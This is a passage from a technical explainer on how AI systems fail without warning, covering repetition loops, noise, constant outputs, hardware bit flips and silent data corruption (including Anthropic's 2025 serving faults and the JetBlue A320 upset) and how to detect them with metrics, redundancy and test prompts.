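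A fluent error differs from degenerate output because it still depends on the input. A model may write that the mat is beside the pond when it is beside the shed, but it would have written a different sentence about a different picture. "Model collapse" is also a separate problem. It is the damage that builds up when developers train new models on text or pictures that older models generated, whereas a good model can fall into a loop on a single request.

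### How a loop feeds itself

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

1. The model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The software converts the scores into probabilities.
3. The software picks either the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or a random one according to the probabilities.
4. The software adds the token to the text, and the model reads the longer text before the next step.

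When a sentence already occurs twice in the text, a language model becomes more likely to write it a third time. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect on a model with 750 million parameters trained on Wikipedia articles. They fed it the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability of each token at every repetition. After one repetition, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The probabilities then kept rising almost steadily until they levelled off, even when the "sentence" was a string of random words. They rose faster and higher for sentences that were probable to begin with. A model's own sentences are usually probable, because the software picks probable tokens.

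Suppose a model has a 20% chance of leaving a loop at each repetition. Every loop then eventually ends, after five repetitions on average. If the chance starts at 20% but halves with each repetition, about 65% of loops never end. Greedy decoding is worse, because the model can't leave the loop while the repetition remains the most probable continuation.

### Why loops start

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) gave the first widely read explanation, which concerned how software picks tokens. It compared several methods by having a model continue the same text with each. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and returns the most probable, got stuck in a loop. Random choice from the whole vocabulary produced the text that was hardest to understand, including an invented word, "umidauda", apparently a species of bird. Nucleus sampling,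 the method the paper introduced, picks at random from only the most probable tokens, for example those that together make up 90% of the probability. Its text was readable but confused whales with birds.

Nucleus sampling did not put an end to loops. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, used it throughout their experiments and still got them. They argue that the cause lies deeper, in the model's internal state, which becomes confined to a small region that it rarely leaves. To measure this, they treat the full list of next-token log-probabilities at each step as a point in space, and calculate what share of all pairs of points are closer together than some distance ε. If the points lie along a line, halving ε halves the share. If they fill a surface, it quarters the share. In general,

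share of close pairs ∝ ε^d

where d is called the correlation dimension. A low d means that the model keeps returning to similar states. In an earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025), d was around 6.5 for normal text and 1.5 to 2.5 for phrases repeated on purpose.

The results of one experiment are hard to explain by token choice alone. The experiment adjusted the randomness at every step so that the next token always stayed equally unpredictable. This should have prevented loops if they were only a gradual loss of randomness, but the model still looped when unpredictability was held below a certain level. At a higher level, exact loops were rarer, but the model reused the same sentence templates or kept returning to one idea.

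Du and Tanaka-Ishii then weakened the parts of the model's stored activity that persisted most strongly from step to step. At a temperature of 0.7 (a fairly low level of randomness, explained below), this raised the share of texts that avoided collapse from 8% to 56%. They counted a text as collapsed if its dimension was 8 or below, so the result depends partly on accepting their measure. That limit is higher than the 6.5 the earlier paper gave for normal text, which suggests engineers would have to set a new limit for each model and setup. Most of the main results come from one small model continuing an encyclopedia article about the philosopher Heidegger.

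Other work supports the idea of a distinct looping state. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) finds that a model's internal activity falls into separate regions for repetitive and non-repetitive text. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes similar traps in models that refine a whole passage over many rounds instead of adding one token at a time. Those models also feed their earlier output back in, so this feedback seems to matter more than the order in which the text is written.

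A competing explanation is that repetition in the training data causes loops. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between repetition in the training text and loops in the output, and greatly reduced loops by limiting models' attention to repeated words during training. Xu and colleagues found that only 0.02% of sentences in their Wikipedia text directly repeat the one before, which seems to conflict with this explanation, but a model may need very few examples to learn that a repetition, once begun, continues.

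### Loops in reasoning models

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a path-finding task and added looping examples at a rate of one in a thousand. These examples made no noticeable difference early in an answer, but once a model had started to loop, the probability that it would continue rose towards 100%.

They also tested open reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps, on problems from a mathematics contest for school students. They counted an answer as a loop if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With little or no randomness in the choice of tokens, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. Another small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for the larger model whose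 answers it was trained on. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest.

Pipis and colleagues attribute this gap between student and teacher to imperfect learning. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact the other 30%. If the student can't tell the correct step from four other plausible ones, it spreads the 70% over all five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact is then the most probable option, so greedy decoding picks it every time. In general, if the easy option has probability p and the student confuses n hard ones, each hard option gets (1 − p)/n.

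Models can also loop when no step is hard. In another version of the path-finding task, a model had to choose among five equally good paths and start again after a dead end. It developed slight preferences that carried over between attempts, so with greedy decoding it kept trying the same paths and solved only 44% of the tasks. With some randomness it solved about 99%. The model's second choice also tended to stay the same, even though it never took that path, so the preference can't come only from reading its own earlier choices.

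However, randomness doesn't repair the imperfect learning. In the task with a hard step, a model with enough randomness to avoid most loops still needed answers 2.7 times as long as those of a model that had learned perfectly. The path-finding tasks are deliberately simple, and Pipis and colleagues say other causes probably contribute to loops in real models.

Sometimes a loop comes from the software around the model, not the model itself. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka lists possible mistakes, such as a wrong end-of-turn marker or code that appends the whole answer again at each step. He suggests checking for these before changing the sampling settings.

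### Noise

A model produces noise when its probabilities are spread too evenly over the vocabulary. One cause is a high temperature. This setting controls how random the choice of token is, because the software divides every token's score by the temperature before calculating the probabilities. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and the right one scores 15 while the rest score 0. The right token has a probability of about 98.5% at a temperature of 1, but only about 3.5% at a temperature of 2.

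| Temperature | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% |
| 1.5 | 31% |
| 2 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.3% |

Real scores don't drop so abruptly, but the example shows how a modest change in one setting can turn a reliable answer into gibberish.

Even at a temperature of 1, a long text gives the model many chances to sample an unlikely token. If nonsensical tokens share only 1% of the probability at each step, a text of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one. That token then becomes part of the model's input, which may now be unlike anything in its training, and this can make the next probabilities less reliable too. Nucleus sampling removes most of these tokens.

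Some output is noise even though the model's probabilities look normal. If an engineer installs the wrong table for converting token numbers into text, the model may assign high probability to each token it picks while the reader sees nonsense, and a monitor that checks only the probabilities would miss the error.

### Constant answers to unfamiliar inputs

A classifier or a network that estimates distances can't loop, because it gives a single answer per picture, but it can give nearly the same answer to every picture. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, compared networks on familiar and increasingly unfamiliar inputs from eight datasets of pictures and text. As the inputs became stranger, the predictions tended to drift towards the best single answer that a network could give without looking at its input. That answer is

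f* = the constant f with the lowest average loss over the training examples

where the loss measures how wrong an answer is. If the loss is the squared error, f* is the average of the correct answers. A network trained to estimate height from pictures taken equally often at 10, 20 and 30 metres would therefore drift towards 20 metres in thick fog, which is an entirely plausible height.

At each layer, a network multiplies its internal activity by learned weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. The signal stays strong for familiar pictures, whose activity fits the weights well, but it shrinks from layer to layer for unfamiliar ones, so the biases increasingly determine their output. Kang and colleagues also found that the biases alone give an answer close to f*.

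For a classifier, f* is the share of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, the network's output drifts towards 10% for each, which any confidence check would catch. But if 95% of the training pictures show an empty mat, the output drifts towards "95% empty", so the network appears confident.

A designer can use the drift by making the safe action the default. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each of ten answers and for declining to answer. A correct answer earned +1, a wrong one −4 and declining 0. With no information from the picture, any answer earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so declining is best. The network declined more often as the pictures became noisier, while an ordinary classifier almost never declined.

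The drift is only a tendency. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including pictures altered on purpose to fool the network, and they can't yet predict when the drift will occur. If it always occurred, confidence scores would detect unfamiliar pictures far better than they did in the ImageNet tests by Li, Lu and colleagues.

Language models behave similarly. In a follow-up, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang and other colleagues found that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble those it learned to give to unfamiliar questions during finetuning. If those answers were "I don't know", the model was more likely to admit ignorance.

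### Models that adapt themselves during use

Some networks keep learning after installation. In winter, for example, the drone's network might adjust to snow without anybody labelling the new pictures. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a popular way to do this, in which the network changes some of its parameters after each batch of pictures to make its answers more certain.

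The danger is that a network can be certain without using the picture. If it answers "empty" with 100% certainty every time, it meets the goal of certainty as well as a perfect network does. If it slightly favours "empty" at first, each adjustment can strengthen that preference, much as each repetition strengthens a loop. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) observed such collapses to a single class in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*. The risk was greater when the network adapted to one picture at a time, to several kinds of damage at once, or to a stream in which one class dominated. A drone that hovers over an empty mat for a minute produces a stream of this last kind.

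A simple remedy is to reset the parameters at regular intervals. In *RDumb* (2023), Press, Schneider and colleagues found that nearly all the adaptation methods they tested eventually did worse than a network that did not adapt, and that regular resets matched or outperformed the more elaborate methods.

### Measuring randomness

Entropy measures how undecided a model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

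The sum runs over all tokens, and the result is in bits. If 50,000 tokens are equally likely, H = log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. In a loop, H approaches zero. For example, if the next token of the repeated phrase has a probability of 99% and 1,000 others share the rest equally, H is about 0.2 bits.

A related measure is the mean log-probability of the tokens that the software actually picked:

mean log-probability = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

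Tokens chosen evenly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 have an average log-probability of −10.8 (natural log), while a loop whose tokens each have a probability of 99% averages −0.01. A monitor that rejects only low values will therefore catch the noise but accept the loop, because the loop's score is close to the maximum of 0.

### Measuring repetition

The usual test for loops measures the share of word sequences in a text that are distinct. In ordinary prose, nearly all four-word sequences are distinct. If a phrase of five different words repeats 20 times, the resulting 100 words contain 97 four-word sequences, but only 5 of those are distinct, or 5.2%. Some papers instead report the share of sequences that duplicate an earlier one, which here is 92 out of 97, or 94.8%.

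This test detects a loop only after many repetitions. The rule used by Pipis and colleagues, 30 tokens repeated at least 20 times, would not flag a five-token phrase until it had occurred 25 times. The test would also miss a loop whose wording changes. In one of their examples, a model kept deriving the same fact before it began repeating a single statement word for word. In a run by Du and Tanaka-Ishii, the share of distinct word pairs dropped only after the repetition was obvious, while the correlation dimension fell as the collapse began. But calculating the correlation dimension requires the full list of token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

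Compression can reveal loops using only the output text. A compression program such as zlib replaces repeated passages with short instructions to copy an earlier one. A 30-character sentence repeated 20 times compresses from 600 bytes to about 45, a ratio of roughly 13. Ordinary English prose of that length usually has a ratio below 2.

Software can also catch noise in the finished text by looking for characters from an unexpected script. A Thai letter in an English description of a garden strongly suggests that something has gone wrong, as it did during a serving fault at Anthropic in 2025. The test misses gibberish in the expected script, and it needs exceptions for foreign names and Greek letters in formulas.

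### Measuring whether answers depend on the input

None of these tests can detect a constant answer, because each examines one output at a time. The operator has to compare answers to different inputs. For a classifier, one useful measure is

dependence = entropy of the average answer − average entropy of the individual answers

Suppose the operator runs the drone's network on test pictures, half showing an empty mat and half an occupied one.

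| How the network answers | Entropy of the average answer | Average entropy of each answer | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly, with certainty | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| "Empty", with certainty, every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "50% empty" every time | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| "95% empty" every time | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 |

The measure is zero for any constant answer, confident or not. But a network that always swapped the two answers would also score 1 bit, so the operator still has to compare the answers with the correct ones.

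Test pictures reveal a constant answer much faster than real landings do, because a network that always answers "empty" gets every picture of an occupied mat wrong. If the mat is empty on 95% of real landings, a working network has about an 8% chance of answering "empty" 50 times in a row, and it takes 90 landings for that chance to fall below 1%.

### Whisper's thresholds

OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper applies two of these tests to its own output. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) published the thresholds in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, and OpenAI's open-source transcription code uses the same values as its defaults. The procedure works like this:

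1. Whisper transcribes up to 30 seconds of sound at a temperature of 0.
2. If the text has a compression ratio above 2.4 or a mean log-probability below −1, Whisper tries again at 0.2, then at 0.4, and so on up to 1.0.
3. If Whisper puts the probability that nobody is speaking above 60% and the mean log-probability is below −1, it treats the passage as silence.

Only the first test in the second step catches a loop, because a loop compresses well and has a high log-probability. Noise compresses badly and has a low log-probability, so only the second test catches it. A mean log-probability of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of e^−1, or 37%. Retrying at a higher temperature makes sense for a loop but can make noise worse. If the last attempt also fails and the passage doesn't count as silence, the code keeps the text.

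An invented sentence can pass both tests. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 1% of the Whisper transcripts examined contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken.

### How often models loop, and what it costs

In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) measured loops in models that turn pictures of documents into text. They ran 496 pages in Brazilian Portuguese through each model and counted an output as a loop if it reached the 8,192-token limit and contained repeated passages.

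| Model | Pages that looped |
|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.7% |
| GLM-OCR | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% |

The differences between these models are large, but some of the lower rates reflect only a few looping pages. After extra training, olmOCR looped on 0.4% of pages in one of the paper's tables and 0.6% in another, or two pages and three. The paper gives no loop rates for the commercial models in its comparison.

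The extra training showed each model pairs of transcripts and, where possible, used looping ones as the examples to avoid. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning alone, it cut the loop rate by 37% to 88% in all five models that received it. Cardoso and colleagues work for the company that developed the resulting models.

Loops also take up a lot of computing time, because each one runs to the length limit. Cardoso and colleagues ran another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on up to 30 requests at once. They calculated that replacing every loop with a request of average length would have shortened the runs by 4%, 10% and 42% on three sets of documents. The run on the third set took 7.3 minutes, and for nearly three minutes at the end the machine processed only loops, because all the requests that didn't loop had finished.

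Normal requests also took 15% to 71% longer on average while a loop was running. Cardoso and colleagues attribute this to the memory that loops occupy. That is plausible, but long requests are also more likely than short ones to overlap with a loop, which may explain some of the difference.

*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) reports a worse case from a system that explains the code of financial software. Loops occurred in 75% to 80% of runs and raised the processing time from 28 minutes to between 40 and 160 minutes. (The paper gives 28 minutes as the time for a batch of 20 transactions in one place and for a single transaction in another.) The model repeated business rules, the name of a program function, or the closing line of a diagram.

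Beam search fixed all three problems, although it had caused a loop in the 2019 experiment. The difference came from a setting that ends the search as soon as it has found enough complete answers. No runs looped with this setting, compared with 60% without it. The tasks also differ, since a diagram has a natural end, unlike an open-ended story. A penalty on tokens that had already appeared fixed only the repeated business rules.

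### Legitimate output that looks degenerate

The lyrics of Daft Punk's *Around the World* are the title sung 144 times. A correct transcript has 432 words and 429 four-word sequences, only 3 of them distinct (0.7%), so it scores as a worse loop on the repetition tests than the phrase repeated 20 times. Tables cause similar false alarms. A log of the drone's hover may correctly contain "30.0 m" in 200 successive rows.

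Encryption keys look like noise. If a model generates a random key from the 16 hexadecimal digits, one digit per token, its mean log-probability is ln(1/16) ≈ −2.8, well below Whisper's limit of −1. If it copies a key from its input, the text looks just as random, but each digit is nearly certain, so the mean is close to zero. The mean log-probability therefore separates a faithful copy from noise.

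| Output | Token entropy | Repetition in the text | Answers to different inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Very low | High | May differ |
| Noise | Usually high | Low | Differ by chance |
| Constant answer | Low or high | Normal | The same |
| Repetitive song | Low | High | Differ |
| Key copied from the input | Low | Low | Differ |
| Fluent wrong answer | Normal | Normal | Differ |

A monitor can avoid some false alarms by comparing the output with what the task requires. A hover log should have one row per reading, so 200 identical rows are fine if the drone took 200 readings. Preventing repetition while the model is writing is riskier. Raschka warns that strong repetition penalties can damage computer code, quotations, tables with recurring field names and even names such as "New York".

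A fluent wrong answer passes every test in the table. In the document experiment, the original Qwen2.5-VL-3B looped on only 0.6% of pages, fewer than the original olmOCR, but its text was less accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1 for similarity to the correct text, it scored 0.55 and olmOCR scored 0.82.

### When to stop, retry or discard

Stopping a loop while the model is still writing can save many tokens. For example, if a typical page takes 600 tokens and 1.4% of pages loop until they reach the limit of 8,192, those pages account for about 16% of all tokens. Stopping each loop at 1,000 tokens reduces their share to about 2%. A length limit is still necessary because the repetition test misses some loops in which the wording changes.

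A retry has to change something, because greedy decoding will normally produce the same loop from the same input. After a loop, the software needs a higher temperature or a different model. For noise, it should lower the temperature or send the request to another machine. Repeated retries help less than the overall loop rate suggests. If loops occurred at random on 1.4% of pages, the first attempt and a retry would both loop on only 0.02%, but harder pages are likely to cause a loop each time. It is therefore reasonable for the software to give up after one or two retries.

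The text before a loop may still be useful. If a model transcribes ten rows of a table and then keeps repeating the eleventh, a person can check the first ten and complete the rest. A program about to act should discard the whole answer, because the missing part might have changed the decision. For example, a model that gets stuck describing a hedge may never mention the child on the mat.

Retrying doesn't help with a constant answer, since the same network will give it again, for this garden and the next. The operator has to take the network out of service or, if it has been adapting itself, restore its last good parameters. The operator also needs to review the answers given since the network last passed a test with known pictures.

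## Corrupted computation: errors that arise inside the machine

If the drone's network suddenly marks every garden as clear, the operator will probably suspect the network. But a good network with a sharp picture can also give a wrong answer because of a fault in the machine that runs it. This can happen in several ways:

- A chip has a manufacturing defect and multiplies certain numbers wrongly.
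- A high-energy particle strikes a chip and flips a bit from 0 to 1 or back. Engineers call this a single-event upset.
- A compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip, turns correct code into wrong instructions.
- A data centre sends a request to a server set up for a different job.

The first three can cause silent data corruption, in which hardware or low-level software produces a wrong result without an error message. After a misrouting, the server may calculate everything correctly but with unsuitable settings. The user can't tell the difference, because the answer may look normal in both cases.

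Many servers have error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits with each value and can repair a single flipped bit. This memory doesn't protect a number while the processor is calculating with it. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes how a particle can change a sum inside the multiplier of an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. The chip then writes the wrong sum to protected memory without reporting an error.

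### What a flipped bit does

AI chips often store numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent, which sets the size of the number, and seven hold the mantissa, its significant digits. If the drone stores a height of 30 metres in this format, the effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits:

| Flipped bit | 30 becomes |
|---|---|
| Sign | −30 |
| Highest exponent bit | practically 0 |
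| Second-highest exponent bit | about 5.5 × 10^20 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 15 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 22 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 30.125 |

A range check would catch −30 and 5.5 × 10^20 but miss 15 and 22, which are plausible heights. Even gross errors are harder to catch inside a neural network, because most of the numbers there have no physical meaning and so no physical limits.

Real faults often do more than flip a single bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the individual logic gates of a graphics processor (GPU), using more than three million hours of simulator time. Some faults turned a result into zero, infinity or "not a number". Most of those that flipped bits flipped more than one.

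### How often it happens

The usual figures for silent data corruption come from Meta's data centres. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), which cites them second-hand, reports that it affected about 1 in 1,000 machines and that a large AI training run can expect an event every one to two weeks. If 1 in 1,000 machines is affected, a job spread over 2,000 machines has an 86% chance of including at least one of them.

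These figures don't show how often users get wrong answers, since an affected machine may make mistakes only with certain numbers. They also leave out undetected corruption. New hardware can bring new faults. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), Meta's account of adding AMD chips to its fleet, lists silent data corruption among the problems it had to resolve. The rate of failed training runs on those chips has more than halved from its peak, but Meta gives no separate figure for silent errors.

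The effect of an error is easier to measure than its frequency, because researchers can inject errors on purpose. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected one fault per trial into three open language models across 13 kinds of task. The software always picked the most probable token, so any change in the answer came from the fault. Errors did more harm while the model was reading the prompt or choosing its first token than later, because the rest of the answer builds on those steps. Parts of a model that expand the data into more numbers dampened errors, and parts that compress it amplified them.

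A flipped bit in a stored model is worse than one in a single calculation, because it affects every later request until somebody reloads the model. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped random bits in a small model with 125 million parameters, at a rate of 3 in 10,000. Some trials ruined the model, and in some of those, one of the flipped bits was enough to ruin it alone.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) found that some faults injected during training caused brief spikes in the model's error, while others left its parameters permanently different. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), the largest immediate disturbance isn't necessarily the most harmful, because some errors fade as training continues.

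### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made some answers from its Claude models worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives these dates:

| Fault | Began | Models | Fixed or rolled back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
| Unsuitable tokens got high probabilities | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
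| The most probable token disappeared | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |

The first fault sent some requests to servers prepared for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could read much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across servers sent more short requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one request misrouted. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The fix reached the last platform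 on 18 September.

The second fault was a wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to an English question might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. Anthropic doesn't give the share of requests affected by this fault or the next one.

The third fault was in the step that picks a token from the model's probabilities. It developed like this:

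1. The model calculated probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler carried out some operations with 32 bits because that was faster on these chips.
2. The operations therefore disagreed about which token was the most probable, and that token sometimes dropped out altogether. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.
3. In August 2025, engineers rewrote the code to fix the disagreement and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary.
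4. The workaround had also been hiding a second error. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly, called approximate top-k, sometimes returned completely wrong ones.

A small rounding difference is enough to cause the disagreement in step 2. Suppose one operation calculates the highest probability as 0.4010, and another rounds the same token's probability to 0.4004, the nearest bfloat16 value. A filter that keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.4010 would then remove the most probable token.

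The shortcut failed only for certain models and numbers of simultaneous requests. Failure also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact method and accepted a small loss of speed.

### Why it took weeks to find them

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish the first complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with the routine change made that day. The three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so they looked like random deterioration. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025),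 a public log entry of 9 September, listed only two of the three faults.

Anthropic tests its models with benchmarks and tries changes on small groups of users first. Those tests didn't show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A small fault is also hard to see in a benchmark score. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and a fault ruins 0.8% of requests. Its expected score falls by 0.64 percentage points, but on a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves the score by 1.3 points. To have a 95% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% false-alarm rate, Anthropic would need to ask about 85,000 questions before the change and another 85,000 after it.

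Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters before each release and developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users. Continuous testing matters most for the misrouting, because testing the model on a correctly configured server can't reveal that requests are going elsewhere.

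A more obvious fault took far less time to find. In February 2024, ChatGPT gave some users gibberish, and OpenAI found the cause within a day. Low-level programs on certain GPU configurations had returned wrong numbers in the step that picks tokens. Tests for randomness and repetition would also detect much of this kind of output.

### The JetBlue upset of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet, in smooth air, when its nose dropped without any command from the crew. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is investigating; the findings are reproduced in NTSB Reports (2025). Of the 124 people on board, 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

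BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigators, reports that the movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The suspected source was one of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help control pitch and roll. JetBlue identified the second ELAC as faulty and replaced it, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. The BEA notice says the movement probably happened while control was switching between the two computers.

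On 28 November, Airbus told airlines in its *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025) to replace the ELAC's latest software, L104, with the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. Airbus warned that in the worst case the fault could move the elevators far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA made the change compulsory the same day. Airbus (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that fewer than 100 still needed the change by 1 December. The FAA estimates three hours of work per aircraft in its *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026).

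### Solar radiation or a cosmic ray

In its alert, Airbus named exposure to solar flares as the danger. But Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025) reports that scientists at the University of Surrey found normal radiation levels at the aircraft's altitude that day. In *Struck by a cosmic ray*, Clive Dyer, a radiation expert at Surrey, suggested that the cause was instead a cosmic ray from outside the solar system. Such particles reach the atmosphere all the time, so this explanation doesn't require a solar storm.

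The evidence for either kind of particle is indirect. A flipped bit usually leaves no trace once the computer has overwritten it. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian space-weather centre STCE, reports that Airbus tested possible causes in a simulator with real aircraft parts and ruled out everything except a bit flipped by radiation. That conclusion depends on how complete the list of possible causes was.

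The official documents are more cautious. The NTSB's preliminary text calls the design of the ELAC software a "possible contributing factor". EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July to replace the emergency order, uses the same phrase for a malfunction of the computer. Neither mentions radiation. Nobody has publicly proved that a particle struck the computer, or explained why L104 was vulnerable when L103+ was not.

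Software can limit the effect of a bit flipped by a particle, though it can't stop the particle. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes the method he helped program for the landing gear of the Airbus A380. The software kept three copies of every critical value and restored a damaged copy from the others. One copy had every bit reversed, so that 00011110 became 11100001. If a fault set all three copies to zero, the reversed copy would no longer be the opposite of the other two, whereas three identical copies would still agree and hide the fault.

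Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that lacked this kind of protection and that the other computers didn't cross-check, though he calls this a guess. It would explain how upsets, which are common, could have such a rare effect. During a solar storm in November 2025, radiation at cruising altitude rose to nearly ten times its normal level, and experts cited by STCE put the rate of upsets at around 60 an hour per gigabyte of memory. If upsets rise in proportion to radiation, there would be about six an hour per gigabyte on an ordinary day, nearly all of them harmless.

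### Repeating the computation

To detect errors of this kind, the drone's computer could run each picture through the network twice and compare the answers. This doubles the computation, and a third run, which allows a majority vote, triples it. What the comparison can detect depends on where the second run takes place:

- On the same chip, it detects a passing upset but usually not a permanent defect, which would spoil both runs.
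- On another chip of the same type, it also detects most defects, but not a compiler fault that affects both chips.
- On a different type of chip with a different compiler, it can detect that too. Anthropic's faulty shortcut gave correct results on ordinary processors.

Different chips also round differently, so their results may not match exactly even when both are correct. Even the same chip may give slightly different results when it repeats a calculation. In *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026), all 44 test calculations gave identical results on repeated runs, but only on one GPU with one set of software, and Khosla warns against assuming the same of other hardware.

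For language models, Huang and colleagues propose repeating the computation of only the first token, where errors do the most harm. This adds one step to an answer of 500 tokens. Both attempts use the same stored record of the prompt, so an error in that record would affect both.

### Test prompts with known answers

An operator can regularly send a few fixed prompts and compare the answers with ones recorded on a sound system. If the software always picks the most probable token, a sound system should give the recorded answer every time, so even one different answer suggests a fault. A changed benchmark score is weaker evidence because scores vary even when nothing is wrong.

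If a fault affects a share f of requests and always changes the answer, the chance that n test prompts reveal it is 1 − (1 − f)^n. For the misrouting at Anthropic, with f = 0.8%, 373 prompts would give a 95% chance. At one prompt a minute, the test would take just over six hours. In the worst hour, with f = 16%, 18 prompts would have been enough.

This assumes that the tests resemble real traffic. They have to take the same route as users' requests and open a new connection each time, because otherwise the routing might keep sending them to the same healthy server. They also have to run at both busy and quiet times, since Anthropic's shortcut failed only with certain numbers of simultaneous requests. To find a defect that affects 1 in 1,000 machines, the operator has to test every machine. It's best to choose prompts for which the most probable token is well ahead of the others at every step,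 so that harmless rounding differences don't change the answer.

### Comparing a served model with a reference copy

With fixed prompts, the operator checks a few exact answers. The operator can instead send any set of prompts to both the served model and a trusted copy, and test statistically whether their answers follow the same distribution. This method can detect smaller changes.

Suppose the reference copy answers "clear" to a question about an ambiguous picture 70% of the time, and the served model 60% of the time. With 100 answers from each, chance typically shifts the difference by about 7 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points is only weak evidence of a change. With 1,000 answers from each, chance shifts it by only about 2 points, so the same gap is strong evidence. If the service provides token probabilities, the operator can compare them directly and needs far fewer answers.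 The reference copy has to run on every sampled prompt, so checking 1% of requests adds about 1% to the computation.

Averages can hide rare errors. Meta compares models trained on its AMD and Nvidia chips and reports that their training losses agree within 0.3%. This agreement is good evidence against a general fault, but the comparison wouldn't reveal one bad answer in 10,000.

A clean reference copy of a model can also help repair a damaged one. *BitFlipScope* (2025) compares the two models' internal activity to find the damaged part, then restores full accuracy by copying in the correct parameters. Without a clean copy, it recovers over 80% of the lost performance by weakening the damaged part's influence.

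### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and there is a much cheaper way to check a multiplication than repeating it. Take

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], so AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

The check has three steps:

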